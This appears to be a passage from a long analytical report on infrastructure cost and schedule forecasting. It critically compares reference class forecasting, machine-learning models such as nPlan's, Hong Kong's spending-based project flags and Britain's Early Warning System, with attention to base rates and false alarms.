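The most direct evidence comes from Britain. In *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, Park (2021) examined 39 large transport projects that the government approved after 2003 and completed before 2019. Their average overrun was 5%, compared with the 38% Mott MacDonald found before the reform, and 62% finished within budget. About half were expected to, because the budgets were P50s.

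The fall from 38% to 5% is based on a weak comparison. Mott MacDonald's 50 projects were large public projects in general, whereas 35 of Park's 39 were roads, which overrun less than most kinds of infrastructure anyway. Park also left out cancelled projects and any cost increases before the design was complete.

Bigger budgets also reduce overruns by themselves. If a department adds 15% to every road budget and changes nothing else, the average overrun will fall even though the department knows no more about any particular road. Park's figures suggest that individual forecasts remained poor, with results ranging from 58% under budget to 176% over and a standard deviation of 40%. The median project came in 5% under budget while the mean was 5% over, so a P50 budget was enough for most projects but slightly too small on average.

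Park's comparison with the United States is more informative. She looked at 68 American transport projects from the same period, whose planners had used Monte Carlo simulation to set budgets that should have been enough 70% of the time. Only 53% of the projects stayed within them. Chance could easily explain why Britain beat its 50% target, but it probably doesn't explain an American shortfall this large. The British probabilities were much closer to what happened, although the two countries differ in more than their forecasting methods.

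Since 2000, Norway has instead required outside consultants to check the cost estimates for its largest public projects. Odeck, Welde and Volden (2015) studied the scheme's effect on roads in *The impact of external quality assurance of costs estimates on cost overruns*. They found the consultants' estimates more accurate than the authorities' own and concluded that the scheme was reducing overruns. They recommended similar checks for smaller projects, where overruns had been very large.

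*Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance* (2022) also reports better results from combining outside checks with estimates that give a range of costs and their probabilities. Neither study isolates the effect of using past overruns. The Norwegian evidence supports having someone independent make the estimate at least as strongly as it supports correcting forecasts with past overruns.

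Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles on the method and found most of them favourable. Many of these articles test the method by applying uplifts to finished projects. Park objects that this can't show how it performs when a project still needs approval and its promoters have a reason to dispute the uplift.

The exceptions in the review help show where the method works. In a study of 420 public buildings in Turkey, it gave the most accurate forecasts before design, but simple regression did better once detailed estimates were available. A study of 110 transport projects in Iceland found no clear reason to adopt it, because the road authority's existing forecasts were already good. *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches* (Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic, 2010) examined road projects run by an Australian state authority. According to Cantarelli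 and colleagues, it found that combining the method with a fixed contingency worked better than the fixed contingency alone, and that a detailed assessment of each project's risks might do better still, though this last result came from a small sample.

More accurate cost forecasts don't always lead to better decisions. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 57 hydroelectric projects financed by the World Bank. Reference class forecasting would have stopped some dams that lost money, but it would also have stopped some that were worth building, and it would not have improved the economic performance of the projects as a group. A uniform uplift raises the forecast cost of every dam, including those whose engineers had estimated correctly.

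### Which projects count as similar?

The imaginary railway has a tunnel, so a forecaster could treat it as a rail project or as a tunnel. The British uplifts raise its £1.1 billion estimate to a P50 of £1.54 billion in the rail class and £1.35 billion in the bridges and tunnels class. The difference is almost £190 million, and a promoter will prefer the lower figure. The P80s are only about £20 million apart, so how much the choice of class matters can depend on the level of risk.

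A narrower reference class isn't always better. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a study of 52 projects in which matching projects on more characteristics made forecasts more accurate but less reliable, because fewer projects were left. They cite another study in which reference class forecasting outperformed other methods only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one.

Officials can at least stop promoters from choosing the most convenient class, as the 2004 transport guidance did by listing which types of project belonged in each category. Other researchers have proposed keeping a broad class and giving more weight to the most similar projects. This uses the data better, but if experts set the weights, their optimism can bias the forecast again. Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok see the same risk in adjusting an uplift because a project seems better than its predecessors, and would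 allow it only on strong evidence.

### Too few projects, or too old

In a class of 46 railways, only about five lie above the P90, so one or two extreme overruns can change it noticeably. Hong Kong's P80 for early estimates depends on even fewer projects. One remedy is to start with a large international class and adjust it as local results come in, using Bayesian statistics, which combine an initial estimate with new evidence. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a simulation in which a combination of this kind had smaller errors than either the reference class or a model of the project alone. Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view still can't predict a result worse than anything in the records.

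Adding older projects makes the reference class larger, but those projects may no longer be relevant. Hong Kong began requiring engineers to list and price each project's risks in 1993, and its estimates seem to have improved afterwards, though the change fell just short of statistical significance. Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok therefore excluded projects that started before then. The exclusion was sensible, but the reason for it is hard to reconcile with the argument that only the outside view helps, since listing a project's own risks is an inside view.

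Britain may have had the same problem. In 2012, a Department for Transport official told the researchers that "the optimism bias added in appraisals is too high against the actual delivery". If the reform had made planners more careful, uplifts based on earlier, less careful forecasts would overcorrect. The solution is to keep measuring overruns. The department commissioned *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, which compares British projects with international data. Hong Kong introduced a standard form so that officials would no longer have to search old files for estimates.

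### When people respond to the uplift

The uplift can also change people's behaviour, a possibility left out of both objections so far. A contractor who knows that a £4 billion railway has another £1.6 billion in reserve has less reason to keep costs down. Flyvbjerg quotes a construction-industry saying that reserves will be spent "simply because they are there".

Spending the reserve would also make the forecast look better than it was. If the line could have been built for £4.5 billion but costs £5.6 billion because the money was available, the records will show that it finished exactly on budget. This is another reason to be cautious about Park's before-and-after result.

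Hong Kong's experience is more encouraging. Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok found no strong evidence that its road projects used up their contingencies, and half of the projects cost less than the early budget. The researchers still advise keeping most of the money away from the people who could spend it. In their example, a contract manager controls a contingency of 10%, the project manager controls another 10%, and the department holds a further 20% for all its projects. The Green Book has a similar rule that contingency should not normally go to the project, because the government can cover its own risks.

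It is harder to stop promoters from lowering the estimate before anyone applies the uplift. Suppose a council honestly estimates a tram at £100 million, and a 40% uplift brings the budget to £140 million, which is what the tram will cost. If the council submits £70 million instead, the uplifted budget is £98 million, £42 million too low. If enough councils did this, the next set of data would show overruns of 100%, the department would double every estimate, and an honest council would find it very hard to get anything approved.

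Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe a remedy that the Department for Transport proposed in 2006. Each project would have a further risk allowance equal to half its uplift. The council would pay at least half of any cost increase within that allowance, and all of any increase beyond it. The council that submitted £70 million would have an allowance of £14 million and a cost increase of £42 million. It would owe at least £7 million of the first £14 million and all of the remaining £28 million, which is at least £35 million in total. The honest council would owe nothing extra. The threat works only if ministers would make a council pay even when the tram is half built and the council can't afford it.

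Flyvbjerg and Kahneman disagreed about how well the method can work against deliberate deception. Flyvbjerg thought it had little potential where politics was the main cause of low estimates. Kahneman told Park that it could work even there, as long as an independent body did the checking. The tram example suggests that someone other than the promoter also has to check the £70 million, because an independent reviewer who just adds 40% to the council's figure will still get the wrong answer.

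## Do models trained on completed projects forecast better than past overruns alone?

A uniform uplift adds the same percentage to every estimate in a class of projects, and a promoter can offset it by submitting a lower estimate. A model trained on completed projects could avoid both weaknesses, but it needs far more examples than the 308 rail projects in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's worldwide collection.

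### From single activities to a finish date

nPlan, a company that sells schedule forecasts, gets around this shortage by training its model on activities instead of whole projects. A construction schedule is a list of activities, such as driving a tunnel or testing the signals. Each has a planned duration and links to the activities that must finish before it can start. In early 2023 the company had 539,569 schedules containing about 359 million activities, according to nPlan's *Model Performance 101* (2023). Few of those projects can have had a tunnel through wet sand, but a great many must have involved pouring concrete and waiting for permits.

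The model learns by comparing the planned duration of each finished activity with the actual one. nPlan gives it more than 160 features per activity, including the float, which is the time an activity can slip before it delays the project. The model is partly a graph neural network, a program that passes information along the links between activities, so its forecast for laying track can account for the tunnel that has to come first. *Resource-Based Time and Cost Prediction in Project Networks* (Mirjalili, Barghi and Shadrokh Sikari, 2025) adds crews and other resources to the network, so two activities that share a crew are linked even if neither has to wait for the other.

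The model produces a distribution of possible durations for each activity. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly draws one duration for every activity and uses the links between activities to calculate a finish date for the whole project.

The simulation can show a delay that doesn't appear in any single forecast. Suppose the imaginary railway's tunnel and stations should both be ready in week 100, when testing starts, and each has a 50% chance of being on time. If their delays are unrelated, testing has only a 25% chance of starting on time, even though nobody was optimistic about either.

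But delays often have a common cause. If four activities each have a 20% chance of running ten weeks late, unrelated delays would hit all four in about one project in 600. If one contractor is short of staff on all four, that could rise to one project in five. A simulation that treats the delays as unrelated will therefore give too narrow a range. *Model Performance 101* doesn't explain how nPlan handles this.

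The method also needs a schedule that includes the links between tasks, which a railway may not have at the strategic outline stage, when forecasts need the most correction. The Department for Transport recommends a cost uplift for rail of 56% at that stage and 30% by the full business case, according to nPlan's comparison of its own model with reference class forecasting, updated in October 2026. nPlan says its model can't replace reference class forecasting, which it advises using until a detailed schedule exists. The model also forecasts only dates, so a minister would still need a separate cost forecast.

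The model's forecast is only partly an outside view because it starts from the team's own list of activities. If the planners forgot that they had to move a gas main, the model can't forecast that activity. Its forecasts for related activities may still include some time for the move, because planners on past projects also left out work, and the activities around the missing work ran late.

### A score for forecasts that give a range

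To score forecasts that give a range of durations, nPlan uses the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which covers the whole range. For every possible duration, the CRPS compares the forecast probability that the work would be finished by then with what happened, which is 0% before the actual finish and 100% after it. It squares each difference and adds up the squares, so a perfect forecast scores zero.

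Suppose a tunnel takes 120 weeks:

| Forecast | CRPS, in weeks |
|---|---|
| Exactly 100 weeks | 20 |
| 90 or 100 weeks, equally likely | 22.5 |
| 100 or 140 weeks, equally likely | 10 |
| 110 or 130 weeks, equally likely | 5 |

For a single-date forecast, the score is the size of the miss. A forecaster who expresses uncertainty scores better than one who is confidently wrong, but a range wider than necessary worsens the score. On average, forecasters score best by giving the probabilities they believe.

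The score means little unless it is compared with another forecast's score on the same projects. In *Debiasing probabilistic oil production forecasts*, Nesvold and Bratvold (2022) make this comparison with a skill score borrowed from weather forecasting. It divides the forecast's score by that of a simple reference forecast and subtracts the ratio from one. A perfect forecast gets 1, one that only matches the reference gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative number. How much a good result means therefore depends on the reference chosen.

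### What nPlan's 2023 test found

nPlan trained its model on a random 70% of its projects, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with different random splits. The results, which the company published itself in March 2023, cover 13,913 test projects. That is much less than 30% of 539,569, perhaps because many of the schedules are successive versions of the same project's plan, but nPlan doesn't explain the difference.

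It compared the model with two standard ways of setting the spread of possible durations, PERT and log-normal. The last four rows show the forecast project duration divided by the actual duration, so a perfect forecast would have 1 in all of them.

| Measure | nPlan | Log-normal | PERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.169 | 0.532 | 0.847 |
| Average ratio | 1.19 | 1.75 | 2.10 |
| P10 of the ratio | 1.02 | 1.28 | 1.53 |
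| P50 of the ratio | 1.14 | 1.63 | 2.04 |
| P90 of the ratio | 1.41 | 2.35 | 2.77 |

These figures give nPlan a skill score of 0.80 against PERT and 0.68 against log-normal. Both scores would be excellent if PERT and log-normal were good forecasters, but nPlan applied one fixed distribution to all activities, whereas a project team would normally set ranges for its own risks. PERT's estimate of a single activity's duration was off by an average of 1,514 working hours, or about 38 weeks of 40 hours, so it wasn't hard to beat.

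If the ratios are forecast over actual duration, as nPlan defines them, both standard methods greatly overestimated how long projects would take, which is the opposite of optimism bias. For a line that took five years to build, an average PERT forecast would have been ten and a half years, and nPlan's about six. On this reading, nPlan's model did well because it overestimated by less than the standard methods, which is no evidence that it can correct a promoter's overoptimistic timetable.

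Another result in the same document is hard to reconcile with this. PERT identified none of the activities that ran more than 50% late, yet a method that forecasts twice the actual project length should predict long delays throughout. nPlan may have inverted its ratio. In that case, projects took about twice as long as PERT forecast and 19% longer than nPlan forecast, so the model was optimistic, though much less so than PERT. An official would need to know whether the ratio was inverted before deciding whether to add time to the model's forecast or subtract it.

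Either way, most of PERT's error ran in one direction, and a list of past results is enough to correct that. Dividing every PERT forecast by 2.1 (or multiplying by 2.1, if the ratio is inverted) would bring the average ratio to 1. Reference class forecasting makes this kind of correction. nPlan didn't try it, so we can't tell from its test how much of the model's lead comes from distinguishing between projects and how much from having the right average.

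### Half the delays, and how many false alarms?

nPlan also reports that its model identified 47.9% of the projects that ran more than 30% late, using only the schedule from the start of the project. A delay counts as identified if the model gave it a probability above 30%. The model could therefore get credit for a delay that it thought probably wouldn't happen.

The bigger problem is that nPlan doesn't report false alarms. Tossing a coin for each project would also identify about half of the delayed ones, along with half of the others. nPlan's figures seem to mean that 1,514 of the 13,913 projects had a delay this long, so the model correctly flagged about 725. That result would be very good if the model flagged almost none of the remaining 12,399 projects, but if it flagged one in ten of them, about 1,240 warnings would be false, and most of its warnings would be wrong.

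nPlan goes on to call the identified delays potentially preventable. But knowing that a permit will probably come late doesn't make it arrive sooner.

The random split probably also makes the model look more accurate than it is. A project from 2018 may be in the test set while projects from 2020 are in the training set, so the model can learn about delays that nobody could have foreseen in 2018. The split can also put one contract from a programme in the training set and another in the test set. Training on older projects and testing on newer ones would fix the first problem.

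In a separate test, nPlan showed experts one real piece of a schedule and three that its AI had generated, and asked them to pick the real one. They chose a generated one about 80% of the time, close to the 75% expected from random guessing, so they could not tell the real piece from the generated ones. This suggests that the AI writes schedules the way planners do, so if planners' schedules are optimistic, the AI's may be too.

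### Newer claims and a railway trial

nPlan now has more than 780,000 schedules and has published two newer figures. It says that its AI called over 85% of delays before they happened, and that nine in ten of the delays it called came true. The second figure at last deals with false alarms. Both refer to activities that finished more than a month late, though, and nPlan doesn't say how many it checked or how far ahead the warnings came. Nor does it give the base rate. If nine in ten of those activities were going to finish a month late anyway, anyone could match the second figure by predicting a delay every time.

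nPlan has also started publishing forecasts for unfinished projects, which is a fairer test of a model because nobody knows the outcomes yet. It expects Ontario's first small modular reactor, at Darlington, to start running in August 2032, 840 days later than the owner's working plan. The project has reached nine intermediate milestones so far, and nPlan's forecast was closer than the plan on six of them. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good about a quarter of the time. The planned dates were also easy to improve on, because anyone who knew that nuclear plants overrun their schedules by 65% on average would have expected delays.

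An infrastructure owner has less reason than a vendor to exaggerate. Network Rail (2020), which runs most of Britain's railway, tried nPlan's software on two projects together worth over £3 billion, the Great Western Main Line and the signalling between Salisbury and Exeter. It announced that the software could have saved up to £30 million on the first, mainly by flagging risks that the team had missed. It planned to extend the software to 40 projects, and then to all its projects by mid-2021. However, the announcement does not report how close the forecasts were to actual outcomes, and the estimated saving depends on the team believing the warnings and acting on them at little cost. The trial shows that a large owner found the software useful enough to buy, but not that its forecasts were accurate.

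### Predicting overruns from the bids

University researchers have mostly worked with less detailed data, often the facts available when contractors bid. In *Analyzing Asset Management Data Using Data and Text Mining*, Williams and Halling (2014) collected data on 1,221 California highway projects. They took the one-sentence description of each project and the names of its five largest cost items, and converted the words into numbers. A program then used the most similar past projects to predict whether each project's cost would be more than 6% over the winning bid, close to it, or more than 3% under. They trained the program on half the projects and tested it on the other half.

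The model was right 39% to 45% of the time over five runs, and 38% to 44% when Williams and Halling added the value of the lowest bid. They conclude that the descriptions contain information about overruns. But their results imply that 260 of the 586 test projects finished close to the bid, so always guessing "close" would have been right 44.4% of the time. Nine of the ten runs did worse. They had also removed 47 projects that finished more than 25% under the bid, because this improved the predictions, but nobody could know which projects to remove until they were complete.

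The words do seem to carry some information. "Bridge" came up 165 times among the large overruns and 21 times among the underruns, though the test set had only about twice as many large overruns as underruns. A later study, *Predicting construction cost overruns using text mining, numerical data and ensemble classifiers*, found that a model using both text and numbers did better than one using numbers alone. That is a reason to include the text, but it doesn't show that the model forecasts better than the base rate.

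*Predictive modeling of low bid deviations in US transportation infrastructure projects* (Baek and Lee, 2025) compares five models, trained on 80% of a set of 2,915 Louisiana bids from 2012 to 2024 and tested on the other 20%. TabNet, a neural network designed for tables of data, did best. It predicts how far the lowest bid will be from what was expected, not the project's final cost, so it can't detect a contractor who bids low and recovers the money through later changes. Its most influential inputs include the number of bidders, and by the time officials know that number, they can usually open the bids and see the lowest one.

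In Britain, bids arrive before the full business case, so a model like Williams and Halling's could inform the final approval, but it would come too late to help ministers choose between a railway and a bus service. *AI-driven risk identification model for infrastructure project* (2025) describes a tool that could be used earlier because it matches the wording of a new project's risks with those of past ones. The tool estimates how often each risk occurs and how serious it is, which helps a project team but doesn't forecast the final cost.

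Other models can't help with approval decisions because they need data from construction. In *Risk-Based Completion Cost Overrun Ratio Estimation in Construction Projects*, Turkyilmaz and Polat (2024) used risk scores that managers update during construction to predict how much the cost estimate had risen since the previous one. Their 110 data points came from 11 projects, and they split the data at random, so the same project could appear in both training and testing, and the model could score well by recognising it. *A machine learning study to improve the reliability of project cost estimates* reports more accurate forecasts on 110 real projects, but those forecasts were also made after work had begun.

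None of these studies is a public, independent test of network models like nPlan's on real infrastructure. Mirjalili and colleagues cut the average error by 23% to 31% compared with models that ignored the links between activities, but they tested on standard research datasets and on artificial projects, which have no promoter seeking approval.

### Against the average of past projects

Only a few studies compare a trained model with the plain average of past results. The most careful one, *Field Features Do Not Explain Greenfield Production Forecasting Bias* (Nesvold and Bratvold, 2022), examined 71 Norwegian offshore oil fields whose operators had forecast production when they decided to invest. Two years after the planned start, the fields had produced about 60% of the forecast on average, partly because many started late.

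Nesvold and Bratvold used several machine-learning models to predict how far each field's production would fall short, based on 16 facts such as the field's size, the depth of the water and the oil price before the decision. They divided the fields into ten parts and tested the models on each part after training them on the other nine. Every model did worse than simply predicting the average shortfall of the training fields, even though some of the 16 facts, such as the number of wells drilled by the fourth year of production, weren't available at the time of the decision.

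A simple outside view did much better than the operators' own forecasts: it was less optimistic and had a more realistic range. The researchers took the production curves of 19 abandoned Norwegian fields, gave more weight to those of similar size, and scaled the result to the new field's expected volume. The method still relied on the operators for that total volume, much as an uplift relies on the promoter's estimate.

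This result comes from oil production, not construction costs, and 71 fields are too few to reveal a weak pattern, so it doesn't prove that machine learning would fail on railways. But many public bodies have no more than 71 comparable projects, and with so few, the average past overrun may be the best forecast available.

*Slipstream*, a benchmark built for a hackathon, makes a similar comparison on 107 real projects that were already under way. It includes a control that predicts the average outcome regardless of the project. With 40% of the work done, the control had a median error of 3.32% on final cost, compared with 3.0% for the best trained model. The control did better on the finish date, with an error of 0.71 reporting periods against 0.93.

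An AI agent, a language model that ran several forecasting tools and chose between their answers, beat the control on both measures, with errors of 2.4% on cost and 0.6 reporting periods on time. But a standard formula based on spending and progress so far was just as accurate on cost, so that gain didn't require AI. On time, the gain over the average was about a tenth of a reporting period, or roughly three days if the periods are months. Neither result helps a minister who has to decide before construction starts.

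*Reference Class Forecasting and Machine Learning* applies both methods to offshore oil and gas projects, but its summary of findings does not compare their scores. The clearest gain over reference class forecasting on the same projects is still from the study of Turkish public buildings that Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed. Simple regression forecast better in that study, but only once detailed estimates existed.

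Machine learning may be more useful for choosing the reference class than for replacing it. Mariani and colleagues use a program that groups past megaprojects by how they behaved, without predefined categories. This could make it harder for a promoter to claim that a tunnelled railway should be compared with bridges. But the program can't add projects to the records, so smaller groups would still mean less reliable uplifts.

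## Can AI spot a project going wrong while it is being built?

Once construction starts, forecasters can use dated records of the government's payments to the contractor as well as the project's plans. Hong Kong has run a warning system based on these payments since 2018. Britain launched a different kind of system in 2025–26, which predicts how officials will rate a project.

### How Hong Kong sets its flags

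Hong Kong's Project Surveillance System covers Category A projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues explain that these have a budget from the legislature's Finance Committee and are ready for tender. The Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *Recent Consultancy Projects* page dates the system to October 2018 and says it draws on 20 years of payments on completed projects. Oxford Global Projects later helped the city's Development Bureau add AI to it. The firm studied HK$450 billion of spending and 2,700 years of combined construction, equivalent to about 540 projects of five years each.

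*Artificial Intelligence*, from Britain's Association for Project Management, describes the method, which takes an outside view in every year of construction. The method's developers divided each past project's annual spending by its final cost, and also by its original planned cost. The normal spending pattern differed between buildings up to 150 metres tall and taller ones, and between other works with planned durations above and below six years.

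A live project gets a flag according to where its spending falls among those past projects:

| Flag | Position among past projects |
|---|---|
| Red | Below the 5th percentile or above the 95th |
| Amber | 5th to 30th, or 70th to 95th |
| Green | 30th to 70th |

Suppose the imaginary railway has spent 10% of its planned cost after two years. If 95% of similar projects had spent at least 15% by then, the railway gets a red flag for spending too slowly. It would also get a red flag if it had spent more than almost all of them.

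The bands also determine roughly how many projects will be flagged. If today's projects spend as past ones did, 10% will be red, 50% amber and 40% green, even in a year when nothing unusual happens. A portfolio of 200 projects would then have 20 red flags and 100 amber ones. Department heads review the amber projects and a senior official chairs meetings on the red ones, so much of their attention will go to projects with nothing wrong.

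Officials could also misread an amber flag as meaning that a project is over budget. Only about one in ten Hong Kong projects overruns, so a project on course to spend exactly its budget is more expensive, relative to plan, than about 90% of its predecessors, and is flagged amber. Flagging such projects suits a government that wants to free up unused money.

Some projects also have good reasons for unusual spending patterns. For instance, if a contract pays the builder only at the end of each stage, the project will look slow between payments even if the work is on time. PolyU's page calls for a review of how payment patterns vary with project type and form of contract, and for a separate pattern for hospitals.

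### A project that had spent 1% of its money

APM describes one project that the system flagged red. The project had an approved estimate of HK$5.2 billion, and its team planned to finish within three and a half years. After the first year, nearly 29% of the time had gone, but the team had spent only 1% of the money. To finish on time and on budget, it would have to spend the other 99% in two and a half years, about 40 times as fast as in the first year. The team forecast that spending would catch up. Because the system had flagged the project, the question of whether that forecast was realistic went to senior officials.

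The cost forecast for the same project is hard to interpret because APM gives two budgets. It first gives an estimate of HK$5.2 billion, then a budget of HK$4.0 billion and an AI forecast of HK$5.1 billion. The forecast is about 28% over the lower budget and 2% under the higher one. Perhaps HK$4.0 billion was the team's own latest forecast, but APM doesn't say so. The red flag makes sense with either budget, since it depends on the percentage spent. The example doesn't show that the AI foresaw an overrun, and APM doesn't give the project's final cost.

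When spending is slow, someone has to ask why, because the spending figures alone don't show the cause. The site may not have been ready, the contractor may have billed late, or the work may be costing less than expected.

### Results from the people who built it

For the next stage, the builders trained a deep neural network to predict final cost. This kind of program learns patterns by adjusting a large number of internal weights. Its inputs were the percentage of progress so far, the planned duration at the final investment decision, and the money spent as a percentage of the approved budget. Oxford Global Projects was surprised by how little data the AI needed.

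APM reports that the AI correctly forecast a red-flag overspend 69% of the time, compared with 3% for flags assigned at random, and that the neural network's error on portfolio cost was about 8% in either direction. Both results come from the people who built the AI. Ricky Lau, who co-wrote the Oxford Global Projects paper, was Permanent Secretary for Development (Works) in 2025, according to the Hong Kong Development Bureau's *Replies to supplementary written questions raised by Legislative Council Members*. The holder of that post chairs the meetings on red projects.

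The 69% probably means that 69 of every 100 red flags for overspending were right. Random flags are right as often as the problem occurs, so the 3% would then be the share of projects that seriously overspent. *LCQ21*, the Hong Kong Development Bureau's July 2025 reply to a legislator, reports that only 15 of the 575 projects approved in the previous ten years had needed a bigger budget so far, a similar share of 2.6%. The system's builders put the share of projects that overran at 10%, so they may have counted only the worst cases as red.

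By any of these counts, the AI had few overspending projects to learn from or be tested on. Nine correct flags out of 13 would give 69%, as would 69 out of 100, but the smaller sample would be far weaker evidence. APM doesn't say how many flags there were, how many overspending projects the AI missed, or whether the builders tested it on projects kept out of its training data.

Doing better than random flags is a weak test, because no government would choose which projects to investigate at random. A comparison with a simple rule, such as flagging every project that has spent more than planned, would be more useful.

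The 8% error applies to a whole portfolio, so errors on individual projects can cancel out. Suppose two projects each cost HK$1 billion, and the AI forecasts HK$1.5 billion for one and HK$0.5 billion for the other. The total is exactly right, but each forecast is off by 50% and useless to the people managing the project. A finance ministry could still use the total to plan its spending.

Past underspending might have predicted that total about as well. Given the average underspend of 15%, an official could have multiplied every budget by 0.85. The Development Bureau says 510 projects with settled accounts cost about 90% of their combined original budgets, so the official's total would have been about 6% too low. That is within the 8% reported for the neural network. This isn't a proper test, because the two sets of projects probably overlap and the 8% may refer to other years. But it shows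 that the AI could have reached the reported result while adding little to the average underspend.

APM also credits the tools with improving budget allocation by 10% and saving nearly €1.5 billion a year. The Development Bureau was cutting costs in other ways at the same time. It says its scrutiny of proposed projects has removed about HK$190 billion, or 16%, from their original estimates. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of any saving came from the flags.

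Projects can run late even when their costs are under control. In November 2026, government auditors found that work on two Hong Kong rivers had finished between 5.1 and 31.1 months late, according to the local news report *渠務署啟德河翠屏河項目延遲完工* (陳, 2026). The causes included design changes, overlapping site boundaries and groundwater. The Development Bureau also told legislators that 11 major projects had missed their completion dates in 2024–25 but had so far needed none of their contingency. A forecast of final cost could easily miss such delays. Slow payments might have revealed them, which would be worth checking.

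The Hong Kong Development Bureau's *PWP 2025 Q1 Report* (2025) already lists projects with their approved estimates, current forecasts and dates. If the Bureau published old flags beside those figures, outsiders could count the hits and misses. The same report shows why an automatic forecast might be useful. An extension to the legislature's building was about 98% complete, and its current cost forecast was still identical to its approved estimate of HK$1,562.6 million. That forecast could be accurate, but projects in Hong Kong usually underspend, so it may just not have been updated.

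### Would earned value analysis do as well?

Project managers already use a standard method, earned value analysis, to compare the work done with the money spent. It needs three figures. Suppose the imaginary railway has a budget of £1.1 billion and is two years into a five-year build. The plan was to have done £400 million of work by now. The engineers judge that the completed work is worth £300 million at the planned prices, and the government has paid £360 million for it.

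Dividing £300 million by £360 million gives 0.83, so each pound has bought 83p of planned work. If that continues, the railway will cost £1.1 billion divided by 0.83, or about £1.32 billion. Dividing £300 million by the planned £400 million gives 0.75, so the team has done only three-quarters of the work it should have done by now.

The delay has reduced spending on the railway and high prices have increased it, so the two effects partly cancel out. A system that tracked only payments would show £360 million spent against £400 million planned, which looks like a project slightly behind schedule or slightly under budget.

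Hong Kong's neural network avoids this if "progress" means the amount of work done, but then it uses almost the same information as earned value analysis. In APM's example, the percentage labelled "complete" is the share of the project's planned time that has passed. If the network uses progress in that sense, its inputs would show that the railway has used 40% of its time and 33% of its money, and it could miss the overrun.

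Ian Heptinstall, a reader of APM's account, pointed out the similarity in 2023 and asked how the two methods compared, but no answer appears on the page. In *Looking for recent insights or updates on the OGP Hong Kong AI-PSS*, Zurlo (2025) asked a cost engineers' forum for anything newer than the 2022 paper, and the one person who replied hadn't found anything either. The nearest evidence is the Slipstream result in the previous section, where a standard formula matched an AI agent on final cost.

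Payments do have an important advantage over earned value, because optimism is less likely to distort them. Earned value depends on someone's judgement of how much work is finished. If the railway's team values its work at £360 million instead of £300 million, the line appears to be exactly on budget. Payment records don't contain that judgement, and Hong Kong compares them with what happened on finished projects. The most useful warning may come from using payments and earned value together, for example when a team reports steady progress on a project whose payments have almost stopped.

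### Britain's Early Warning System

NISTA's annual report on major projects (2026) describes a British AI tool, the Early Warning System, that flags projects at risk of moving to a red rating. It doesn't forecast cost or a finish date. The tool uses the quarterly data that departments already submit for the Government Major Projects Portfolio, the official list of the country's most complex projects. In *Hacking major projects*, NISTA's lead data scientist, Grindlay (2026), calls it a machine-learning system "to indicate poor project performance", which is a broader claim than predicting a rating.

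NISTA is adding the tool to its existing reviews and says the tool has already helped forecast the health of projects, especially those NISTA isn't actively monitoring. NISTA doesn't report how many red ratings the tool predicted, how early it predicted them, or how many of its warnings were wrong.

There are not many cases to learn from here either. At the end of March 2026 the portfolio had 189 projects, of which 34 were rated red (three more than a year earlier), 109 amber and 29 green. The other 17 were exempt from having a rating published. In April, the government cut the portfolio to about 80 of its most complex and significant projects. A model trained on the old portfolio now has to work on a smaller set of harder projects, where red ratings may be more common.

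### Why most warnings can be wrong

Even an accurate tool can produce mostly false alarms when the problem is rare. Suppose a tool watches 150 projects, and 10 of them will turn red within the next six months. It catches 80% of those 10 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 140:

| | Turn red | Don't turn red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 126 | 128 |
| Total | 10 | 140 | 150 |

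Only 8 of the tool's 22 flags (36%) are right. Its developer could truthfully advertise that it flags 80% of the projects that later turn red, or that it classifies 134 of the 150 projects (89%) correctly. But a program that never flagged anything would classify 140 of them (93%) correctly.

The tool may still be worth having. Reviewers who followed its flags would look at fewer than three projects for each one they found in trouble, compared with 15 if they picked projects at random. If an early review costs much less than the problems it prevents, 14 unnecessary reviews are acceptable. But officials may get used to false alarms and stop taking the flags seriously.

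Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few troubled projects. If the tool wrongly flagged 5% of the healthy projects instead of 10%, there would be 7 false alarms and just over half of the flags would be right. If it caught all 10 troubled projects but still wrongly flagged 10% of the healthy ones, only 10 of the 24 flags would be right.

It also matters what officials could have guessed without the tool. Many projects that turn red will already have been amber, with costs rising or dates slipping. A tool that flags them may be right without giving officials new information, so NISTA would need to compare its warnings with those from a simple rule, such as "flag every amber project whose forecast cost rose last quarter".

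### What a red rating records

The example above treats a red rating as the problem to predict, but a rating is only an opinion, often from the person running the project. Senior responsible owners send NISTA a new rating every quarter. NISTA publishes its own rating instead only if, in the past six months, it has actively supported the project or the project has had an independent review.

Suppose 20 projects are in serious trouble, but only 12 are rated red because the owners of the other eight report amber. A model that predicts 10 of the 12 reds appears to catch 83% of troubled projects, but those 10 are only half of the total. The model may also flag some of the other eight because their data look bad. A test against the reported ratings would count those flags as false alarms, and developers trying to improve the score would train the model to stop giving them.

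NISTA finds the tool particularly useful for projects that it isn't actively monitoring. Those projects are also the most likely to be rated by their own owners, so the tool may be hardest to check where officials most want to rely on it.

If owners tend to report amber until independent reviewers change the rating to red, a model might learn to predict which projects are about to be reviewed. Its forecasts of the rating would be good but of little use to NISTA, which already knows where it is sending reviewers.

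This is less serious if owners report trouble late than if they never report it. If they usually admit it in the end, a model that predicts the red rating six months ahead gives useful early warning. If they never admit it and no reviewer finds it, the model has no examples of it to learn from. Owners don't always have a reason to hide trouble, since a red rating also brings extra help from NISTA.

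Even honest ratings are a poor substitute for results. A red rating is meant to show that delivery looks unachievable, but NISTA's report says that red "does not mean failure" and often reflects a project's complexity or early stage. Projects may also turn red while officials reset their budgets and timetables. If ministers raise the railway's budget from £1.1 billion to £1.6 billion, its owner can honestly change the rating from red to green, even though the railway costs as much as before.

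Projects can also end badly without a red rating. Of the 42 projects that left the portfolio in the year to March 2026, seven closed early, but only three of the 42 were red when they left. Another had no published rating, so at least three of the seven were amber or green. Governments close projects for political reasons as well as poor performance, so these ratings weren't necessarily wrong. But a model trained to predict red ratings would miss these projects even if its predictions were accurate.

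### Do ratings match results?

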